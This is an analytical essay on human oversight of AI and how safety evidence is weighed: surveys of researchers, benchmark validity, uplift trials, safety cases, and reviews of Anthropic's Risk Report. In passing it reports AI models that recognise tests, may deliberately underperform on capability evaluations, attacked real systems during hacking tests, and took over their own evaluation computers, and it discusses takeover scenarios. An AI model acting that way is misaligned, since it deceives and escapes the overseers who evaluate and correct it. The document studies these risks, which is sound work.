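European law will require human oversight of AI used to grade exams. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which also include many used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Under the article, overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

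Awareness is probably a weak defence against automation bias. Dissanayake's participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, and most still missed the hidden defects. The article's other requirements could do more good, particularly if they lead companies to give overseers better information and enough time.

The policy researcher Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. If they can't, the requirement may be worse than useless, because it gives governments a false sense of security about adopting a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence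 that its form of human oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share the worry about an illusion of control but are more hopeful about fixing it. This group of psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They also want several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while developers look for errors that build up across thousands of scans and a compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the rules. Oversight would then depend less on one person's attention, although each layer would need time and authority to act.

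Anthropic's data supports Green's doubts about whether people can supervise AI effectively, but it comes from programmers approving commands. A doctor or teacher reviewing one important decision may be much more careful. Human oversight can also serve purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. Someone refused a job may want a person to hear her appeal even if that person is no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify claiming that the person makes the system safe.

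Companies could test that claim by planting known errors among the cases their overseers review and counting how many the overseers catch. Bainbridge warned that staged failures damage operators' trust. That warning would apply here too, so companies might do better to run such tests occasionally than to use them routinely to keep people alert.

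## Surveys of AI safety researchers and their methods

AI safety researchers say they would like to do more experiments on people, such as planting known errors to test an overseer, than they do now. The best evidence about their views comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), for which Jessica Bo and five colleagues in Canada surveyed 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them.

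Each person named a main area of research. Thirty-two chose technical work, such as training models or writing proofs, and 26 chose sociotechnical work, which includes psychology, sociology and human-computer interaction. Another 25 chose governance, meaning policy, law and economics. The remaining ten chose normative work, mostly philosophy, and were too few for most of the comparisons. Bo and colleagues defined "human research" as collecting new data from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork.

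### Agreement about risk and disagreement about method

Respondents rated how often they did human research and whether they would include it in their work. Every group gave higher ratings on the second question, but the gap doesn't measure unmet demand, because one scale ran from "never" to "always" and the other from "definitely not" to "definitely". It is also easier to approve of a method than to spend months using it. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because everyone answered the same questions. Sociotechnical researchers did more human research than technical or governance researchers, and were keener to do it.

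Across the whole sample, people preferred field studies to lab studies, which is close to what Sloane and Moss asked for in 2019. Respondents showed no significant preference between quantitative and qualitative methods.

Bo and colleagues then described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for dealing with each. Some methods involved people and others didn't. For the risk that AI causes human extinction, the options included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems and running automated tests for misaligned values.

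For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. Among technical researchers this advantage was 0.32 points smaller (p = .017). Among governance researchers it was 0.24 points smaller, which could be chance (p = .084). The advantage also shrank by 0.33 points if the risk lay in the future and by 0.38 if it was less serious. Adding up these estimates gives the advantage of human methods for each risk:

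| Risk | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Loss of less common languages | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers don't reject human research. They favoured it for studying biased decisions, were close to neutral about using it to study extinction and programming skills, and preferred other methods only for studying the loss of languages. Sociotechnical researchers also saw less advantage in human research for future harms, presumably because nobody can observe how people behave around a system that doesn't exist yet. Irving and Askell faced the same difficulty in 2019.

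Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" human methods. Their data show only that technical researchers value these methods less than sociotechnical researchers do, and would look the same if the sociotechnical researchers overvalued them. To tell which group is right, we would need to know how useful the methods are. Bo and colleagues also disclose that all six have done human research, although three also work on technical AI safety.

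The groups seemed to disagree less about how dangerous the risks were than about how to study them. Respondents rated each risk by combining its likelihood and severity, and the ratings did not differ significantly by discipline (p = .17), though with about 30 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Governance researchers did rate the risks as more imminent, averaging 2.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.12 for sociotechnical and 2.02 for technical researchers. That question asked how likely it was that the harm had already appeared, so governance researchers may have known of more cases.

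Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration with other disciplines, significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers. This could help explain their preferences or result from them.

None of the four risks concerned whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. A theorist who sees little use in interviewing users about programming skills might still want experiments on debate judges, as Irving did.

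### Doubts, habits and money

Some interviewees had good reasons for distrusting research with human participants. A policy manager at a non-profit called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher who wants more research with human participants agreed that some studies can't answer their research questions. A normative researcher objected to how experimenters measure "trust in AI". A technical researcher in industry pointed out that companies update their models too often to test every version on people.

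Some of these complaints apply to the experiments on AI assistance, which were mostly short and often did not test the AI alone. But computational research has validity problems too. The same industry researcher complained that benchmark designers invent a "totally arbitrary" scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness. Doubts about validity are therefore a good reason to reject particular studies, but not to prefer computational methods in general.

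Other reasons were more about habit or status. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Others disliked how messy human data is. A theorist avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". One doctoral student had an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and building artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the student was fitting social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed any work with human subjects.

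The survey gives some idea of how much each kind of reason matters. Respondents rated how far various barriers had kept them from doing human research, from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one:

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that human studies are robust or useful | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Uncertainty about how to do them | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
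| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Technical researchers were no more likely than sociotechnical researchers to say that doubts about usefulness had held them back from doing human studies. They were more likely to say that they didn't know how to do the studies or that they preferred existing data. This suggests that teaching technical researchers how to do human studies would change what they do more than arguing that the studies are useful. But the question applied only to people who had felt such barriers, and someone who had never considered a human study might not count doubt as a barrier.

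Lack of time was the biggest barrier overall, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding. Neither differed significantly between disciplines. One technical researcher had planned a neuroscience study of people working with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. A sociotechnical researcher put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. These figures come from two people and describe very different projects; an online experiment costs far less than a neuroscience study, and training a large model costs far more than $1,000. But even a much smaller difference in cost would influence what people choose to study. The researcher who gave the lower figure had a colleague who was running a large human study and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a benchmark paper takes only a few months.

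Cost therefore affects how much evidence of each kind exists. Carro and colleagues collected far more verdicts from AI models than from people, more because of price than because of which verdicts they trusted. Readers who judge a method by how many papers use it will tend to favour the cheaper one.

More funding would not be enough if the studies were poor. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", their term for including human participants mainly to make research look well founded. If a conference required a human study in every safety paper, it would probably get many small, careless studies.

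The sample limits how far these results apply. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two fields together, so people with no interest in the other field were less likely to take part. About 91% of respondents worked in North America or Europe and 71% in universities. Only seven worked in industry, where companies decide how to supervise their models. The interviewees had volunteered and probably already liked human research. Bo and colleagues think they missed the strongest sceptics and so underestimated the differences between disciplines. That is plausible, but they could not test it.

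### Other surveys of experts

Three other surveys are often useful for showing what AI experts believe, but none of their main analyses tested whether answers differ by discipline.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field describes two outlooks. Some people see AI as a tool that we can switch off if it misbehaves, and others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The evidence for two distinct outlooks is fairly weak, because Field counted beliefs as linked even if their correlation was only 0.25, so many respondents presumably held some beliefs from each.

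Field surveyed safety researchers, other academics and people in industry. On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for other academics and 3.57 for industry respondents. But all the published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Everyone in the sample had studied or worked in machine learning, so Field couldn't compare engineers with social scientists.

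Many respondents knew little about AI safety. For instance, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name. Of those who knew the term well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The reverse is also possible, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also asked respondents to read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, and then rate the same statements again. Their ratings hardly changed, which is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since they read for only a few minutes.

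Field compares the two outlooks to machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering approach", which reasons from existing systems, and a "philosophy approach", which reasons about very advanced ones. Both approaches are common among technical researchers. An engineer who wants to fix the faults of current models may disagree with a theorist who proves theorems about perfect debaters as much as either disagrees with a psychologist.

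The earliest of the three surveys, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked 92 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of them agreed with each practice, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model. Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording raised agreement. Experts can easily support "extensive measures" to identify risks when the survey doesn't specify what those measures would cost or who could stop a launch.

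Schuett and colleagues tested for differences by gender and by sector, but not by discipline. People at the AI companies agreed most with the practices, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. This difference was highly significant, but the researchers counted every rating separately even though one person could give 50 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. They found no significant difference for any single practice.

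Respondents' disciplinary backgrounds may have affected their answers. A quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard way for companies to manage risks across the whole organisation. That was the highest share for any practice. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to their own wording, but they also recommend that future surveys include experts in safety engineering, organisation studies, human-computer interaction, aviation and nuclear power, the fields that have studied human supervisors for longest.

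*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a broader group of experts on AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and weapons of mass destruction. Of the 303 invited, 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be.

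Uuk and colleagues show how many experts from each field put a measure in their top ten, but don't test whether the fields differed. They also group experts by subject rather than discipline, so an expert on AI and democracy might be a political scientist or a programmer.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. These assumptions let experts compare the measures in principle, but they exclude most of what worries a social scientist. Uber recorded its safety operators at work, but managers rarely watched the recordings. An expert who assumed good execution would have rated that safeguard highly. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may have made their results too optimistic, and several respondents complained about them.

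The feasibility result has a similar problem. At least 91% of the experts supposedly considered each measure feasible, but this means only that at most 9% ticked a box saying the science or technology was not mature enough. Respondents weren't judging whether a company would pay for the measure or whether its staff would follow it.

### Maps of the published research

Studies of published papers show what researchers do without relying on self-reports. Most of these studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and harm from existing systems. That division only loosely matches the one between engineers and social scientists, since many ethics papers are mathematical and some safety papers report experiments on people.

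Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and mapped who had co-authored with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field. Within five co-authorship steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the field labels among the same authors. The two fields are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would explain.

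Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields is fragile is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels. Nearly all of that concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers. They also classified 51% of the authors in their network as "mixed" because their papers used keywords from both fields. This makes the boundary look less sharp, though it doesn't show that half of the authors work in both fields, since one keyword was enough for the classification.

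Roytburg and Miller trace the division to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that attention to future catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that people already suffer. Engineers object that demands for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Both complaints are common, but a map of co-authors can't show whether they caused the separation or whether it arose because the researchers work in different departments and go to different conferences.

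In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of AI safety and AI ethics papers as disengaged from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they applied the label to any paper that neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined the two fields' concerns. A paper on making image recognition work in fog has no reason to do either, so the figure is a poor measure of hostility or neglect. Moreover, 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers did at least mention the other field.

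An AI model assigned these labels. The two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial figures are a better guide to how reliable the labels are, because an AI's explanations can persuade people even when it is wrong, though the model may well have noticed things the researchers had missed.

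Almost no safety papers used methods that involve the affected people in design. The fields engaged with each other most often over human values. Among papers that combined the fields' concerns or attacked the other field outright, about a third dealt with moral reasoning and a similar share with learning rewards from people, compared with about a tenth each among the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the papers that combined the fields' concerns or attacked the other field did. So engineers and their critics mostly argue about whose preferences a model should learn, and seldom about the parts of engineering where human judgement matters less.

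Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had earlier reviewed 383 safety papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and argued that the field is much broader than its reputation for worrying about extinction. They found that the largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and they present AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Their method may have favoured that conclusion. They searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. They left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on advanced AI appears. They also excluded papers tied to a single application, which could have removed studies of, say, radiologists using AI.

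### What surveys of opinion cannot settle

A survey can show that most experts favour independent audits, but not that audits find dangerous faults. Uuk and colleagues call for evidence that safety measures work, including data on how incident rates change after companies adopt them. Similarly, even if every researcher in Bo's survey had preferred experiments on people, that would not make debate any safer or more dangerous.

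Agreement among experts is some evidence for a view if they reached it independently. But experts with the same training can make the same mistake, and most of these surveys recruited people through the organisers' own networks. The choice of experts also depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, and points out that a discipline's boundaries affect who is treated as an expert and invited into public debate. A survey using this definition would include many more people who study bias, privacy and labour, and could produce different results even if nobody changed their mind.

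Some of the disputed questions are also not for experts alone to answer. Researchers can estimate how often a human reviewer misses a dangerous action, but the people exposed to that risk have a stake in how much of it is acceptable and who should bear it. Schuett and colleagues recommend surveying the public as well.

Surveys would be more informative if researchers predicted the results of experiments in advance. Before Anthropic's planted-command test, for example, someone could have asked engineers and psychologists what share of the testers would refuse a dangerous command, then seen which group came closer. Repeating this over many experiments would show which group's predictions deserve more weight on which questions. However, skill at predicting how programmers treat permission prompts might not carry over to predicting how judges respond to a highly persuasive AI.

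## Weighing unlike evidence in one safety judgement

A company deciding whether to release an AI agent may have a theorem about its oversight procedure, a set of benchmark scores, a trial in which people supervised the agent, and a few months of incident records. It has to combine these four kinds of evidence into one decision, though they have no common unit and any of them may measure something other than what its name suggests.

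### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a company tests how safely its model handles conversations about suicide by counting how often the model refuses to answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even though it fails to help anyone who needs it. An accurate count of refusals may therefore be a bad measure of safety. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic used much the same example in a November 2026 post on safety testing.

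Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, much like measuring democracy or intelligence. Their framework has four levels. People start from a broad idea, such as being safe for someone in a crisis, which they may understand quite differently. They then settle on an explicit definition, build an instrument such as a set of test conversations with a marking guide, and use it to get scores. The company's refusal test goes wrong at the instrument level, because it counts every refusal as a success, and no sensible definition of safety would do that.

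Separating the levels also helps show who should take part in which argument. Doctors and people who have been suicidal should help decide what a safe answer includes, while a statistician can work out whether 200 test conversations are enough.

Many benchmarks would do badly by this standard. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by Andrew Bean, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define what they are testing, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a model's small lead was due to chance.

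Engineers can reply that a test doesn't need a perfect definition if it predicts what happens in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a check of whether a test does this. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in the test, though one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but it was a poor guide to how often a particular model would ignore a warning, which is closer to what someone needs to know before releasing it.

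### Trials of AI's effect on people

If benchmarks leave people out, the obvious remedy is to run trials with people. The usual design is an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. The name causes some confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers often use "uplift" for help that makes someone more dangerous, while others use it for any measurable improvement.

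These trials have validity problems of their own. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 of the studies. The samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If researchers split 110 people into two equal groups, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 37% and 63%. They would probably miss an effect half that size.

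Trials of whether AI helps people make biological and other weapons have often been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two Anthropic trials, one in a laboratory with 8 people and another with 30 experts, and an OpenAI trial with 100 people. Suppose eight people are split evenly, and three of the four with AI succeed compared with one of the four without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so a trial this small can't show that the AI is harmless.

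*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that AI agents helped people reproduce the results of scientific papers faster. The study had only five participants, and it may also be biased because all five were co-authors and knew when they were using an agent. They published detailed logs of their sessions so that others could check for bias.

A control group is harder to arrange in an AI trial than in a drug trial. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that patients who don't get an experimental drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere, whereas people told to use only the internet can easily open a chatbot. Even if nobody cheats, researchers have to decide what counts as normal working conditions. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its advantage over whichever older tool the control group gets.

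The AI may also change during the trial. An interviewee who was planning a three-month cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started to refuse requests it used to accept, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives an update at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some people receive it, the comparison is no longer fair. Researchers can rerun a benchmark when a newer model comes out, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new people, who by then may have become better at using AI.

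Several oversight studies have the same difficulty. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues published their first experiment on people questioning GPT-3.5, by which time much better models were available. Kim and colleagues avoided unannounced updates by giving all participants prepared answers from a fictional assistant, but this made the conversation less natural.

These faults bias the results in different directions. AI's effect looks smaller if control participants secretly use it, or if the participants given it don't know how to use it well. Both errors would falsely reassure a company checking whether its model could help a terrorist. In a trial of human oversight, attentive volunteers can make supervision look better than it will be in a real workplace. Researchers therefore need to work out which way each fault would bias a particular conclusion before they discount the trial.

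*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes that such studies stop aiming for statistical power. After piloting their protocol on volunteers, the researchers decided that a trial should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators did not yet need a single yes or no. This approach makes sense for discovering how a risk arises, but it is less help to a company that has to decide next week whether to release a model.

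Paskov's interviewees proposed a remedy that would suit larger questions, which is to run experiments during staged product releases. Companies often stage releases because they can't give everyone access at once. If researchers could influence who gets access first, they could compare thousands of people in real workplaces at little extra cost. This would work well for measuring whether reviewers become careless, but nobody should use it to test whether a model helps people make weapons.

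### How a safety case joins evidence

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and attaches each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, rather than averaging the evidence. In UK AISI's sketch of a safety case based on debate, for example, theorems support the claim about the protocol, and experiments with judges would support the claim about human input.

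Because these claims depend on each other, strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose a theorem guarantees correct verdicts whenever judges err on fewer than 1% of the questions that debaters steer them towards, and a trial leaves the company 70% confident that its judges are that good. Even if the theorem is flawless, the argument justifies only about 70% confidence, and raising that figure would take a better trial.

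Evidence can also pile up behind a single claim. Imagine that a company starts with even odds that its model is safe. It runs two tests, and a safe model is ten times as likely as an unsafe one to get each result. If the tests are independent, we multiply the odds:

1 × 10 × 10 = 100 to 1, or about 99%.

If the second test only repeats the first, it adds nothing:

1 × 10 = 10 to 1, or about 91%.

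The remaining chance that the model is unsafe is about nine times greater in the second case, even though the company has the same two results in both.

Most real tests share some of their errors. Suppose a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes any given test 10% of the time, which gives the same ratio of ten to one. Suppose also that 5% of unsafe models can tell when they are being tested and behave well every time, while the rest pass each test independently, by luck. Two passes now give odds of 19 to 1 that the model is safe, or 95%. Further passes add little, because the odds can never exceed 20 to 1. Treating ten passes as independent would give odds of ten billion to one.

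This is a realistic worry. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than the company can detect, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies the problem to a future in which AI agents produce most of the evidence about their successors. The agents would share training data and methods, the people reviewing their work would share biases, and the papers would share assumptions. Ten papers might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The overall judgement could then be badly overconfident even if every paper were right about its own experiment.

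Comparing papers two at a time can miss connections among them. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these doesn't help you predict another, but knowing any two gives you the third. The connections between papers can also change when a model gains a new ability, because every paper whose conclusions depend on the model lacking that ability may fail at once. One partial remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each claim depends on others, but it can only account for shared assumptions that somebody has noticed. Another is to rely on a few key papers, but then the judgement depends on who picks them.

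Even a committed engineer has a reason to want human trials, because their errors may be unrelated to those of the tests a company already has. Suppose the company starts with even odds that a model is safe, and one test favours safety 10 to 1. That puts the probability of safety at about 91%, and a second 10-to-1 test that merely repeats the first would leave it there. A small human trial that favours safety only 3 to 1, but has unrelated errors, would raise the odds to 30 to 1, or about 97%. The trial would lose this advantage if the model detected that it was being tested in both the trial and the original test.

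Field records seem to offer this independence, but they depend on someone finding the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached the internet during hacking tests and attacked real systems. The company found three cases, then a fourth only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed and that staff were gathering for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

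The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots. All four incidents came from the same kind of mistake in the settings of tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere.

### Two judgements from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, had to combine evidence about AI in general. It warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a system will do in the world. Dobbe had criticised the previous edition for defining safety mainly by a model's outputs.

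Much of its evidence about people appears under risks to human autonomy, where it covers automation bias, weakening skills and AI companions. One study it cites found that after clinics began using AI assistance, their doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that skills fade without practice. But the study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

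It is reasonable to treat automation bias as an effect of AI on people, but it also makes human approval a weaker safeguard. If a company argues that its agent is safe because an employee approves each action, evidence that employees are inattentive bears directly on that argument. A policymaker who classes this evidence only as an effect on society could easily miss its relevance to the agent's safety.

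Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines eight claims in its section on misalignment to argue that the risk of catastrophe from particular models is low. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. On its own, each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

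Moving from there to "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent. A model that recognises tests would undermine two of them at once, because Anthropic presumably also relied partly on tests to judge its earlier models. The company lists undetected test recognition among the section's limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is trustworthy.

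METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

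So the conclusion rested on evidence about what the models could not do. Engineers are best at collecting this kind of evidence, but it goes out of date as models improve. Evidence about people seems to have mattered little, even though the safeguards Anthropic describes include reviews of proposed code changes. Where people do those reviews, the safety argument depends partly on the share of bad changes they catch, and that share will matter more once the models' limited ability is no longer the main protection.

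METR's agreement adds less than a second opinion usually would. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find faults in its reasoning but would not have known about evidence it left out. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. More importantly, the reviewers weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. If they would have reached the same verdict 95% of the time when the risk was low and 50% of the time when it was high, their agreement would raise the probability of low risk from 50% to only about 66%.

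Anthropic gave METR much better access for a November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), sharing extensive private data on how far its models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain the difference. But with the private data, METR could test Anthropic's conclusion without relying only on Anthropic's summary.

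### Who has to prove what

Both METR reviews concerned models that already existed. People disagree more sharply about future models, for which there can be no record of harm.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, argues for acting before there is one. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a reason not to wait. Scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again, but people who wrongly judge a very capable system to be safe may not get a second attempt.

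Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a more sceptical view. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI and draw on careers spent assessing predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine the steps by which a disaster would happen, and they expect new risks to look more like old ones than alarmed experts suppose. They accept that software can do great damage without any will of its own, and that developers and governments need to deal with this rather than wait for a disaster.

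The two sides disagree even when they look at the same incident. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked outside databases and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, and that these agents mainly lacked the ambition to take full control and a view of humans as obstacles. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though they still find the case worrying. More detail about the incident probably wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about how likely later systems are to acquire what these agents lacked.

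When the possible harm is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability can justify early action. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a delay, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. No trial could measure a change that small, so the decision has to rest partly on theory. But the same calculation would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster, so the sceptics are right to ask for a specific account of how the catastrophe would happen, particularly since some of the steps can be tested now, such as whether supervisors notice when an agent breaks its instructions.

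The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

This dispute doesn't divide engineers from social scientists either. Green's proposal for government algorithms puts the burden on the same side as Christiano does. A theory about people, such as Bainbridge's, may also justify early action.

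Whoever bears the burden needs an accepted way to meet it, and none exists for loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She worries that people are arranging for outsiders to audit safety claims before companies make claims precise enough to audit. Good behaviour by current models doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

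### Paying for both kinds of evidence

The value of a human trial may depend on what kind of problem alignment turns out to be. In an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two imaginary worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems exploit every gap in their instructions and oversight, so a partial solution can be dangerous because it makes people feel safe. In "Basinland", training tends to make a nearly aligned system fully aligned, and several partial solutions can add up to a good one. A supervisor who catches 60% of bad actions would provide useful protection in Basinland, but in Adversaria the system would learn to exploit the 40% that the supervisor misses.

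Irving doesn't know which world we are in, and he used the talk to argue for bringing in more disciplines. He estimated that only a few thousand person-years had gone into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches. He also thought engineers' wish to automate human feedback had obscured how much of it remains, since researchers still check data and outputs by hand.

UK AISI's Alignment Project funds work across these fields. Its cognitive-science strand combines engineering goals, such as better ways to train models on human judgements, with scientific questions about what helps people judge a system that knows more than they do. For example, UK AISI asks whether raters do better after discussing a case, or when their confident answers get more weight. Carro's experiments with debate judges have since found little benefit from either.

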